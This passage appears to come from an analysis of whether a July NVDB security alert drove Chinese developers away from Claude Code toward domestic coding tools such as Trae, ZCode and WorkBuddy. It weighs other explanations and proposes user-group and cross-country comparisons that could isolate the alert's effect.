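The effect of marketing is harder to judge. Tencent's spending on promotion rose by only 6 per cent in the third quarter, while its research and development spending rose by 42 per cent, which is evidence against advertising as the main cause. But Tencent also lost 15.2 billion yuan on its new AI products in the quarter, and it had let people use WorkBuddy free for a limited time, which is an effective way to attract users even if the computing power given away does not appear in the advertising budget.

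The merger of coding with office work probably had the largest effect on the published numbers. Office workers greatly outnumber programmers, and WorkBuddy and Doubao Work were built for them. The growth of these tools is real and commercially important, but there is no reason to suppose that most of their users had ever used Claude Code, so even a very successful alert would probably have contributed little to it.

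### Comparisons that could separate them

A useful comparison would start by counting weekly users of one coding tool in the same way before and after 8 July. ByteDance could do this for the Chinese and international editions of Trae. If, for example, use of the Chinese edition rose by 30 per cent in eight weeks and use of the international edition rose by 20 per cent, general enthusiasm for agents and shared improvements to the program might explain the 20 per cent. The other 10 percentage points would need a cause more specific to China. That could just as easily be a new Doubao model as the alert.

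Different groups of Claude Code users would help to narrow it down further, since the events of that summer did not affect them equally.

| Claude Code user in China | NVDB alert | Employer's ban | Possible loss of Claude account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba engineer using Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freelancer using Claude through a reseller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freelancer using GLM | Yes | No | No |

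The freelancer using GLM is the most informative case because only the alert applied to them. If many such freelancers left Claude Code soon after 8 July, the alert would be a likely reason.

Zhipu may be able to check whether the alert led its subscribers to switch from Claude Code to ZCode. It gives them a larger allowance when they use GLM in ZCode, so it must have some way of recognising that use. Some people would have switched to try ZCode's own agent, which Zhipu released about a week before the alert. But the agent was also available abroad, where the NVDB's warning mattered much less, so Zhipu could compare how quickly subscribers in China and elsewhere switched. If both groups switched at the same pace, the new agent and the larger allowance would probably be enough to explain the switch.

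JetBrains could provide an outside check if it repeats its January survey in 2027. It would need to publish Claude Code's share in China for January 2026, May to July 2026 and January 2027, along with the shares of Trae, Qoder, CodeBuddy and ZCode. It would also need to ask which model people use inside each tool.
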